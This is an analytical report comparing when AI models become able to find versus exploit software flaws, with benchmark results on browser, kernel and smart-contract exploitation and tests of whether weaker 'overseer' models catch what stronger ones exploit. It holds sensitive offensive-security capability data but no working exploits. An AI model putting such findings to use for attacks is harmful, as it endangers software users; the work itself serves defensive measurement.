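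### Exploitation in steps

A count of finished exploits does not show how close the failed attempts came, so Anthropic grades crashes in five tiers, from an ordinary crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Each model has to find the flaws itself. Anthropic runs it once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and records the worst crash it can cause.

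Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten programs. It caused more than twice as many minor crashes as the older models, so it had probably improved at finding mistakes as well as at exploiting them. It still caused about 60 minor crashes for every complete takeover. That ratio overstates how far detection leads exploitation, because many of the crashes may be harmless.

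*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a finer scale, dividing exploitation into 16 capabilities in five groups. It tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the fix, which shows where the flaw is, and has three runs of up to 300 turns against the engine with its normal defences switched on. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which selected models reached each stage.

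| Model | Reaches the faulty code | Triggers the flaw | Gains partial control inside the sandbox | Gains control beyond the sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

The first column means little, because the fix shows where the flaw is. In the later columns, the weaker of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested mostly triggered flaws but could rarely do anything with them, while the stronger ones mostly failed to get out of the sandbox. Many stopped well before using up their turns, so more turns would probably not have helped much. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley replaced their standard setup with OpenAI's coding tool.

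*ExploitGym* (2026), by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, covers more kinds of software. It tests models on 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the model gets a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. In the main test, with the usual defences off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Mythos Preview on 157.

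The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws can be exploited at all. If 65% are exploitable, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those. Opus 4.7, a newer model than Opus 4.6, solved only 7, and the transcripts show that it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. A more persistent attacker using the same model might therefore succeed despite its low score.

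Wang and colleagues count a success only if the model uses the flaw it was assigned. Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Often the model found a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Sometimes it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Some of these other flaws may already have been public, since the software was old. But in these runs, models found and exploited a flaw within the same two hours, which leaves an overseer with an equally strong model no time to repair it.

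Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing several models on the same flaws in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Microsoft Windows kernel. For each flaw, a model first had to produce a crash to prove it understood the flaw, and then a full exploit. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 flaws and exploits for 8, while Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits. On Windows, Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes and 8 exploits. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and the small Sonnet 4.6 produced 13, but neither completed an exploit.

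Producing the Windows crashes with Mythos Preview cost about $2,200 in total, and producing the exploits cost $15,700. Each exploit cost roughly $2,000, about 16 times the $120 or so for each crash. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had estimated that exploiting a flaw cost about 10 times as much as finding one. The two ratios measure different things, because building a crash from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still, exploitation remained much more expensive, even with a model that could do it often.

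### Later models

OpenAI's later results suggest a smaller gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score requires the model to use every flaw to run its own code. On ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%, against 30.3% for Sol. If 65% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two thirds of those. OpenAI removed the time limit for these runs, so the scores are not strictly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17.5%, which was measured with a two-hour limit.

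Perfect scores on old flaws may partly reflect memory. OpenAI's *path to astra* cites this concern as the reason for a new test, which uses 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 39.0% of attempts. OpenAI's headline figure for Sol is 5.5%, but a footnote attributes that to the limit of 300 turns and gives 11.5% for runs that met fewer limits. The 11.5% figure is the fairer comparison, and it makes Astra's rate about three and a half times Sol's, not seven times. Some of the 20 flaws may also be impossible to exploit under the rules of the test.

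The drop from 100% to 39.0% suggests that GPT-6 Astra had learned something about the older flaws, or that the newer ones are harder. Browser defences stopped most of its attempts on the newer flaws, but during the test it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

Anthropic says that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and the crash ladder. In OpenAI's comparison, Mythos 5.1 scores 30.4% on ExploitGym, close to Sol and well below GPT-6 Astra.

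None of these scores measures the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. *FrontierCyber*, a test by the security company Irregular, comes closer, because the model receives a goal and a real system with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had not identified, so part of its advantage came from finding flaws. The total does not show how many of GPT-6 Astra's 140 failures came from not finding a flaw and how many from not being able to exploit one.

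Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, OpenAI reports that experts who tested the model without its safeguards got it to exploit previously unknown flaws in hardened browsers and run its own code there. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and the experts may have given the model more help than Irregular did.

Progress in finding flaws is harder to measure, because the best models had already nearly solved every test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI looked instead at curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and gave four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was any better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result is what one would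 expect if detection had matured earlier than exploitation, but it would also fit if curl simply had few flaws left, and one program cannot settle the matter.

### When detection is the harder task

Two groups of researchers found what looks like the opposite order. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws, in 25 systems, for which organisations had paid rewards. The best scores were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch (writing a fix). Different agents led on different tasks, but the pattern also holds for single agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 5% on Detect, 57.5% on Exploit and 87.5% on Patch.

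EVMbench tests AI agents on flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released it in February 2026. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that EVMbench's best agent detected 45.6% of 120 flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching when told which mechanism was broken. EVMbench's creators concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck.

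The tasks behind these scores differ in what the model receives and what it must produce. The last two rows of the table come from a set of recent thefts that Peng and colleagues added.

| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, Detect | The running system and its code | A working exploit for any listed flaw | 12.5% |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The same, with full details of one flaw | A working exploit for that flaw | 67.5% |
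| EVMbench, Detect | The code | A written report, scored by the share of flaws it identifies | 45.6% |
| EVMbench, Exploit | Contracts on a test blockchain | Taking funds from them | 72.2% |
| Recent thefts, Detect | The code | A written report that identifies the flaw | 65% |
| Recent thefts, Exploit | A copy of the blockchain from just before the theft | A profitable theft | 0% |

BountyBench's Detect task requires an exploit, so an agent that found a flaw and described it correctly but failed to exploit it would score nothing. In the terms of the first section, Detect tests for *E*, the point at which a model can both find a flaw and exploit it. The Exploit task tests for *B*, the point at which a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has pointed out. Finding and exploiting a flaw is at least as hard as exploiting one that has been pointed out, so the gap between 12.5% on Detect and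 67.5% on Exploit cannot show that models exploit flaws before they can detect them.

The gap does show that finding the flaw was a large part of the work. Zhang and colleagues first told the agents the general type of weakness, then gave them the title of the original report, then the whole report. The agents scored higher as they got more information. Most could exploit many flaws they could not find.

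Detect and Exploit in EVMbench also differ in that Detect rewards an agent for finding every flaw, while an attacker can profit from just one. EVMbench projects have three flaws on average. If an agent had a 45.6% chance of finding each of three flaws, independently of the others, it would find all three only about 9% of the time, but it would find at least one, which can be enough for an attacker, about 84% of the time. The two headline scores also do not cover the same set of flaws, because the exploit tasks are a selected subset.

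Hints in the exploit task give better evidence about the order. Peng and colleagues cite EVMbench's result that hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The agent could build almost any exploit for these flaws once it knew where to look, so *B* came before *D*, the point at which a model can detect the flaw unaided. An attacker working alone has to wait for *D*, so the window is zero. An attacker who learned of the flaw from someone else could exploit it before *D*.

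Peng and colleagues doubted that EVMbench's scores would carry over to real attacks. About 36 of its 40 projects dated from before August 2025, so models might have read about the flaws in training. When they repeated the test with more combinations of models and tools, the best detection score was 47.5% and the best exploit score was 61.1%. They then collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model in the test had been released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws it was graded on. Five agents each tried to exploit all 22, and all 110 attempts failed, even with six hours for each.

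Real attackers had already exploited all 22 flaws, so the ones the agents failed to exploit were exploitable. The agents mostly read code without settling on a plan, or gave up after their transactions failed. The detection score may be too high, though, because the grading did not penalise false positives. An agent that listed dozens of suspicions could get credit for a flaw that nobody reading its report would have picked out.

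The failure of all 110 attempts did not hold for smart contracts in general. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test on 12 contracts with flaws that had come to light since January. The model had up to eight attempts to find each flaw and exploit it in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds, and older Anthropic models exploited some of them. The extra attempts and the different choice of contracts may explain much of the contrast with Peng and colleagues, whose agents had one attempt at each theft. For these 12 contracts, at least, a model that could find and exploit every flaw arrived within months of the real attacks.

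### Browsers, kernels and smart contracts

Browsers are the clearest case of AI models finding flaws before they could exploit them. In February 2026, a model could find many flaws in Firefox that it could not exploit even with the sandbox removed. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that later that year the gap between finding and exploiting had shrunk to months or less for some browser flaws, though most of its attempts on recent V8 flaws still failed.

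In kernels too, detection usually comes before exploitation. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand searches it had not exploited any of them. When it already had an account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. The clearest exception is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an exploit that gave an outsider complete control, within several hours and without human help. Carlini and colleagues say they might at first have judged the flaw unexploitable, because they would have expected a standard defence to block it. They recognised the danger only because the model had built the exploit. In that case, detection in the strict sense, which includes recognising the danger, came no earlier than exploitation.

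Finding flaws in smart contracts is not consistently easier than exploiting them. The selected flaws in EVMbench were harder to find than to exploit, but the reverse was true for the recent thefts. Ordinary business software varies as well. In one BountyBench system, any user could delete another organisation's project because the program never checked for permission. Someone who understands that flaw already knows how to use it, so there is hardly any gap between being able to find it and being able to exploit it. By contrast, the agent in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) identified flaws in 82% of its attempts on networked machines and exploited them in 44%. Some of that detection was easy because the agent was recognising software versions with known flaws.

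The number of obstacles between a mistake and the harm it can do best explains these differences. Browsers and kernels have many obstacles. When Wang and colleagues switched the usual defences back on, Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 successes, GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of 120, and Opus 4.6 repeated none of its 15. An attacker may need only a few transactions to exploit a simple flaw in a smart contract. The window therefore depends partly on defenders' choices, and a well-defended program can have one even when the mistake is easy to spot.

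Some of those obstacles may not last. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible without a further flaw from defences that only make it tedious. A model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply, so the window between finding flaws and being able to exploit them is likely to shrink where it depends on human attackers losing patience.

A test that could settle the order would date both thresholds for the same flaws. It would need recent flaws that no model had seen in training, each with a confirmed exploit, from browsers, kernels, smart contracts and ordinary applications. Researchers would run a series of models of different ages on every flaw, with the same budget and normal defences switched on. Each model would do three separate tasks:

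- Find the flaw and explain why it is dangerous, with a penalty for false positives on repaired copies of the same program.
- Exploit the flaw after being told where it is.
- Find and exploit the flaw with no help.

The earliest model to pass each task reliably would give *D*, *B* and *E* for that flaw. Xiao and colleagues came closest to doing this, but their models started from the published fix, so the test could not show when models became able to find the flaw unaided.

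Results should show the full distribution of windows rather than an average. Suppose that 60 of 100 flaws had windows longer than three months and the other 40 had none. An overseer with a one-month lag and a two-month repair time would fix only the 60 in time. The average window could be well over three months even though attackers could still exploit the other 40.

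## Whether weaker models can see the flaws that stronger models exploit

An overseer whose model is weaker than the attacker's has to use it to find the flaws that the attacker's model can exploit. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a few of the flaws that the model had found, and several groups soon gave the same code to weaker models. Some reported that cheap models could detect the flaws and others that hardly any could, but they were testing different abilities. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, and a model that can do both may still get its severity wrong.

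### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

The best-known test comes from Stanislav Fort, a founder of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small, cheap or downloadable models the single function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. Each model got one question and no tools, but Fort told it that the relevant data came from the network. All eight found the flaw and rated it serious. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI had released it eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Seven models also outlined a plausible exploit, though Fort did not have them build one.

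The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because it depends on what happens when the program compares numbers that are very far apart. Fort's grades for the same eight models ran from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the real fix. Kimi K2 came close, and the other six found part of the flaw or none of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

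Fort also showed more than 25 models harmless code that looks like it has a common database flaw. Several small models correctly classified it as safe, but many larger ones and GPT-OSS-120b did not. He concluded that no model is best at everything and that the system around the model matters more than the model. That conclusion benefits a company that sells such a system, although Fort published the full transcripts for others to check.

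A later benchmark, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, also found an uneven ranking. Mythos came 15th out of 17 at finding one kind of access-control flaw in web applications, behind a downloadable model that cost $4.29 a run. Its true rank may be higher, because Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others and it was looking for many kinds of flaw at once. If the unevenness is real, a weaker overseer will sometimes miss easy flaws and catch hard ones.

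Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that Fort's prompts gave the answer away. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt named the comparison that goes wrong and told the model to think about it. Semgrep simply asked five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find the vulnerability in the file, and gave each model eight attempts per flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 attempts, and as a secondary finding in 18 more.

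Semgrep then showed the models only the faulty function, without Fort's hints. Four of the five identified the FreeBSD flaw in 31 of 32 attempts. The models still struggled with the OpenBSD flaw, fully explaining it and recognising the danger in only 2 of 40 attempts. DeepSeek R1 described the mistake correctly but concluded that the code was safe, so it did not detect the flaw by the definition used here.

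An overseer who does not know where a flaw is can still isolate it by showing the model each function in turn. This only helps if the model does not flag the sound functions.

### The cost of false alarms

A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on both the original and repaired versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time. On the repaired version, they raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs, often with technically incorrect arguments. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, while three models were wrong about the repaired version every time. A program that always answered "flawed" would also have caught every flaw, so the eight-out-of-eight result means little without a test on sound code.

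Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. A model catches all 10, but it also flags half of the 9,990 sound functions:

- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.5 = 4,995
- all alarms: 4,995 + 10 = 5,005
- share that are real: 10 ÷ 5,005 = 0.2%

At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 21 working weeks to check them. If the model flagged only 1% of the sound functions, there would be about 110 alarms, of which 9% would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag only one sound function in a thousand. Repaired functions look almost the same as flawed ones, so the model would probably flag fewer than half of the sound functions in ordinary code. But flaws are so rare that even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms.

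An automatic check can filter out many of the false alarms. Programmers can build a version of a program that stops with an error whenever it uses memory it should not touch. The model writes an input that should trigger the suspected flaw, runs the program on it, and drops the suspicion if no error occurs. If the model writes a working input for 8 of the 10 flaws, the 5,005 alarms shrink to 8, all of them real, and the overseer loses 2 flaws that the model had flagged. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview such a check, whereas Fort's models had to answer just from reading the code.

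The check is harder for the overseer's model than recognising a flaw, but easier than building an exploit. In Xiao and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 Windows flaws and exploited none. An overseer who kept only the flaws that this model could exploit would have discarded all 13. Semgrep warns against such filtering because the model may be unable to exploit a real flaw.

A memory check can't detect the many flaws that don't involve memory. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data, counts 81 flaws that the project had confirmed in 2026 by November. He attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. A memory check would probably have missed most of the other 67. Other automatic tests may exist for some of those, but someone has to decide what the program should do before a test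 can show that it did something wrong.

### Finding flaws in whole programs

Fort answered the objection about hints with a scanner that needs none. According to Fort's *System Over Model*, the scanner shows a cheap model every file in a program. The model writes a briefing on what the file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times, using a text search through the rest of the code. The scanner never runs the program.

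Six models each searched the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw three times. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had previously raised a false alarm on the repaired function every time, but it raised none in three runs on the repaired file. The reviews seem to have helped a great deal, although this score counts only alarms about that one flaw, not others in the same file.

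Fort then used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected mistakes remained after the reviews. He examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one as a real mistake, and the security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of this, including the tests on known flaws and a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost less than $100. The new finds are better evidence than the old flaw, because Fort could not have fitted the prompts to mistakes that nobody knew about. But people and other AI tools picked out the real mistakes at the end, so the cheap model did not find them alone.

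The scanner also missed many flaws. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some went undetected by every model Fort tried. His results for the scanner do not include the OpenBSD flaw on which the models had disagreed earlier.

*System Over Model, Tested* is an independent rerun of Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two downloadable models. It reports that the scanner initially missed the flaw with both models. Gemma 4 31B reported a safety check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw, but its three reviews disagreed and the scanner dropped it. On further runs, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's reviews kept it in 11 of 14, so the first result was misleading for both models.

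Repeating the search did not get rid of the false alarms. A model with a two-thirds chance of spotting a flaw in one run would spot it at least once in three independent runs 96% of the time, but every run can also add new false alarms. Gemma's first run ended with 30 reports, only one of which described a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. An extra step, in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, cut the 30 reports to 5. The same step kept the FreeBSD flaw in all five trials when tested on it separately.

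Stronger public models did better when they could divide up the work. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another security vendor, chose the files, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each split them into parts. A separate agent searched each part and could also look at the rest of the program. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw, and another in the encryption library Botan, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws Anthropic had disclosed in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another encryption library.

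Semgrep had given Opus 4.6 the same OpenBSD file eight times without getting a correct answer. When shown only the faulty function, the model had explained at least two of the flaw's three elements every time. Dividing the file therefore probably explains most of Vidoc's better result. The table compares the tests of the two flaws.

| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
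| The function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models, in full |
| The function, without hints | 31 of 32 attempts by four models | 2 of 40 attempts, in full |
| The file, with one general question | 2 of 40 attempts | 1 of 40 attempts |
| The file, in parts chosen by the model | 6 of 6 attempts | 3 of 6 attempts, all by Opus 4.6 |
| The file, through AISLE's scanner | 13 of 18 attempts | No result |

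For the FreeBSD flaw, these results suggest a window of at least eight months between detection and exploitation. GPT-OSS-20b, released in August 2025, found the flaw in two of three scans, and Mythos Preview was the first AI model known to exploit it. But an overseer would also have needed the scanner, which Fort wrote only after the flaw was public. For the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 had the clearest success without hints, and it was only two months older than Mythos Preview.

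Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes his own tests in an article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He had Sonnet 4.6 work through the old code in steps, with a written journal to track its ideas. Sonnet identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 then demonstrated it with some guidance from Provos. He knew the answer in advance, so this is weak evidence that a model could find the flaw unaided. His later work provides stronger evidence, because GLM 5.1, a downloadable model, found an unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years and produced a working demonstration without his help. A smaller model could not follow the procedure at all, so below some level of ability, a model cannot use the automatic checks that would make up for its weaker judgement.

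### The search of curl

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, but other AI tools had already searched the code. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *curl up 2026 summary* that tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those were for security flaws. In May 2026, Mythos Preview searched 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team rejected four of them, three as false positives and one as a bug that didn't affect security.

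Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models had already found nearly everything that Mythos Preview could find. Reported serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise came after Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so it might reflect heavier spending. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false positives and judged severity better.

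Later finds showed that curl still had many flaws. The project's June release fixed a record 18. AISLE had found 6 of them, more than any other security organisation (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). One of the 18 was 25 years old, so it was in the code when Mythos Preview searched it. By October, AISLE's tools had led to the discovery of 35 published curl flaws, the most of any finder (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*).

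These finds support part of Epoch AI's reading, since searchers who did not name Mythos Preview among their tools kept finding flaws that its scan had missed. They are also evidence against the idea that earlier tools had found nearly all the flaws within reach. The comparison between models is not a fair one, because several AISLE engineers worked on curl for about a year with a mixture of models, while Mythos Preview's May result came from a single scan.

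In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software, found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the flaw before its release. Stenberg thought a successful attack through it was unlikely, and Anthropic does not say which model the service uses. If the flaw was already there in May, every earlier search missed it, which would show that an overseer can find dozens of flaws and still miss the most serious one.

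### Judging severity

In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. The maintainers' verdicts, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sets out, were:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary mistakes.
- 3 were not mistakes at all.
- 1 was the wrong way round, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

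91% of the reports identified a real mistake, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The curl team had recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. Even so, 80% of these reports described ordinary mistakes, compared with an average of about 43% for the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

Judging a flaw's severity seems to depend more on the ability to exploit it than finding the flaw does. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives partly to its skill at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected weakness is real. Provos used Opus 4.7, a stronger model than GLM 5.1, to assess the severity of his 18-year-old flaw. Confirming the highest rating would have required a working exploit, which the model refused to finish. In Vidoc's test on wolfSSL, the closest attempt identified the right place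 and a missing check, but was wrong about which check was missing and therefore about what an attacker could gain.

An overseer can avoid ranking flaws by fixing every mistake it confirms, which works while the list is short. Thirteen days after curl received the 45 reports, 11 of the mistakes in them were still unfixed.

On this evidence, a weaker overseer can recognise simple flaws in isolated code. With a careful search procedure and an automatic check, it can also find many such flaws in whole programs. For subtle flaws, the overseer may have to be only a few months behind the best models, and even then it will miss some. It is least reliable at judging how severe a flaw is, and needs help with this from people or a stronger model.

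### A fair test of a weaker overseer

Nobody has measured how many exploitable flaws an overseer misses at a given lag. Most of the tests above used the same two flaws, and the testers already knew that the code contained a flaw. Many tests used three runs per model. A model that succeeds in all three might have a true success rate as low as 37%, because at that rate it would still succeed in all three about one time in twenty.

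A test with recent flaws, equal budgets and repaired copies of each program could show when models become able to detect flaws and when they become able to exploit them. It could also show whether weaker models can detect the flaws that a stronger model exploits. For this, researchers would start by collecting about 100 flaws that the stronger model had found and exploited. Other people, who did not know the flaws, would write the search procedures. Models 3, 6 and 12 months behind the stronger one would then search the whole programs, both with and without automatic checks.

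Each model could file only 20 reports per program, ranked by severity, so it could not succeed by flagging everything. Whenever a model missed a flaw, the researchers would show it the faulty function alone. If it then recognised the flaw, it had failed at searching, and a better procedure might help. If it still missed it, the overseer would need a better model. Deliberately hidden flaws would need a separate test, since all the flaws in this one arose by accident.

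The result would be a miss rate for each lag. If the model 3 months behind missed 5 of the 100 flaws and the model 12 months behind missed 40, an overseer using the older model would miss 35 more flaws that the attacker could already exploit.

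## How long secret flaws stay secret

An overseer as capable as the attacker can still miss a flaw if it does not look in the right place. Before AI models could search code well, skilled people on both sides searched it themselves, and some of them kept the flaws they found secret for years.

### A private stock of exploits

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The exploits came from a private group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records do not include another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

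Analysts looked for three dates for each exploit: when BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, when the exploit worked reliably, and when an outsider made the flaw public. To find the last date, they spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching public databases and mailing lists. This is what had become of the flaws by March 2016:

| Status | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Disclosed by an outsider | 75 |
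| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in abandoned software | 13 |
| Removed by accident when programmers revised the code | 21 |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Programmers had removed 21 flaws that nobody outside BUSBY was known to have detected, so a flaw can disappear without an overseer finding it. In a few other cases, an outsider had found a mistake without seeing the danger and described it on a mailing list as an ordinary error. Ablon and Bogart counted these flaws as disclosed, but under this report's definition, the person had not detected the flaw. The public catalogue listed another flaw as a way to stop a system from working, while BUSBY was using it to gain extra privileges.

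Once BUSBY had found a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to exploit it. About 71% of the exploits took a month or less, although the slowest took 955 days. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally took longer than building the exploit. By contrast, Anthropic estimated that with Claude Opus 4.6, an exploit cost about ten times as much as finding a flaw. The comparison is biased in BUSBY's favor, because its records cover flaws that its researchers had already judged worth exploiting, while Anthropic's figure includes many failed attempts.

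### Why 6.9 years and 5.7% a year do not match

Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average from BUSBY's discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure (95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, half lasted about 5 years or less, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

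These figures come from 127 exploits with a known discovery date. About half were still secret when the records ended, and averaging only the others would have made the average too short. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. To extend the results beyond the records, they assumed that a flaw faces the same risk of disclosure every year, and the 6.9-year average depends on that assumption.

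They also estimated how much of its stock of exploits a holder would lose each year. They calculated the share that outsiders had disclosed in each year, then removed those exploits before starting the next. The median share was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days.

If every flaw had a 5.76% risk of disclosure each year, the average life would be about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of about 13.5%. The two results differ for several reasons:

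- The 5.76% is a median, so a few years with many disclosures hardly affect it. The yearly shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.
- The yearly stock included flaws that programmers had removed by accident and flaws of uncertain status. The life estimate left both out, which raises the share that outsiders disclosed.
- The stock mixed new flaws with old ones that had already survived for years. Disclosures came fastest early in a flaw's life.

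*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) describes the 5.7% as the risk that someone else discovers a flaw within one year, but that is too low for a newly found flaw. If a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years, the risk over that period averaged about 17% a year. The 17% may be too high for the whole stock, because the life estimate left out some flaws. A government needs the figure for new flaws when deciding whether to keep one secret, and the figure for the whole stock when planning how many exploits to replace each year.

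### What public bug records show

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used reports to software makers to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL.

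These figures are revised. The study's first version had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because one of Google's automatic testing tools had reported the same flaw more than once. Herr and colleagues then checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and removed those that came from a single finder. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates. It is probably too low, because the project's records credit only one of the two parties known to have found its most famous flaw.

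The method can miss rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw once its fix is public. A project that fixes flaws within a week leaves little time for a second report. But researchers also watch where others are finding flaws and search there too, so some duplicates may not be fully independent.

Herr and colleagues rejected the idea that only about 6% of flaws are rediscovered within a year. Comparing only new flaws removes part of the disagreement, because BUSBY's rate of 17% a year is within their range of 10.8% to 21.9%. The figures still differ over shorter periods. At a steady 17% a year, outsiders would have disclosed about 5% of BUSBY's flaws in the first three months, whereas in the public records 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had been rediscovered by then.

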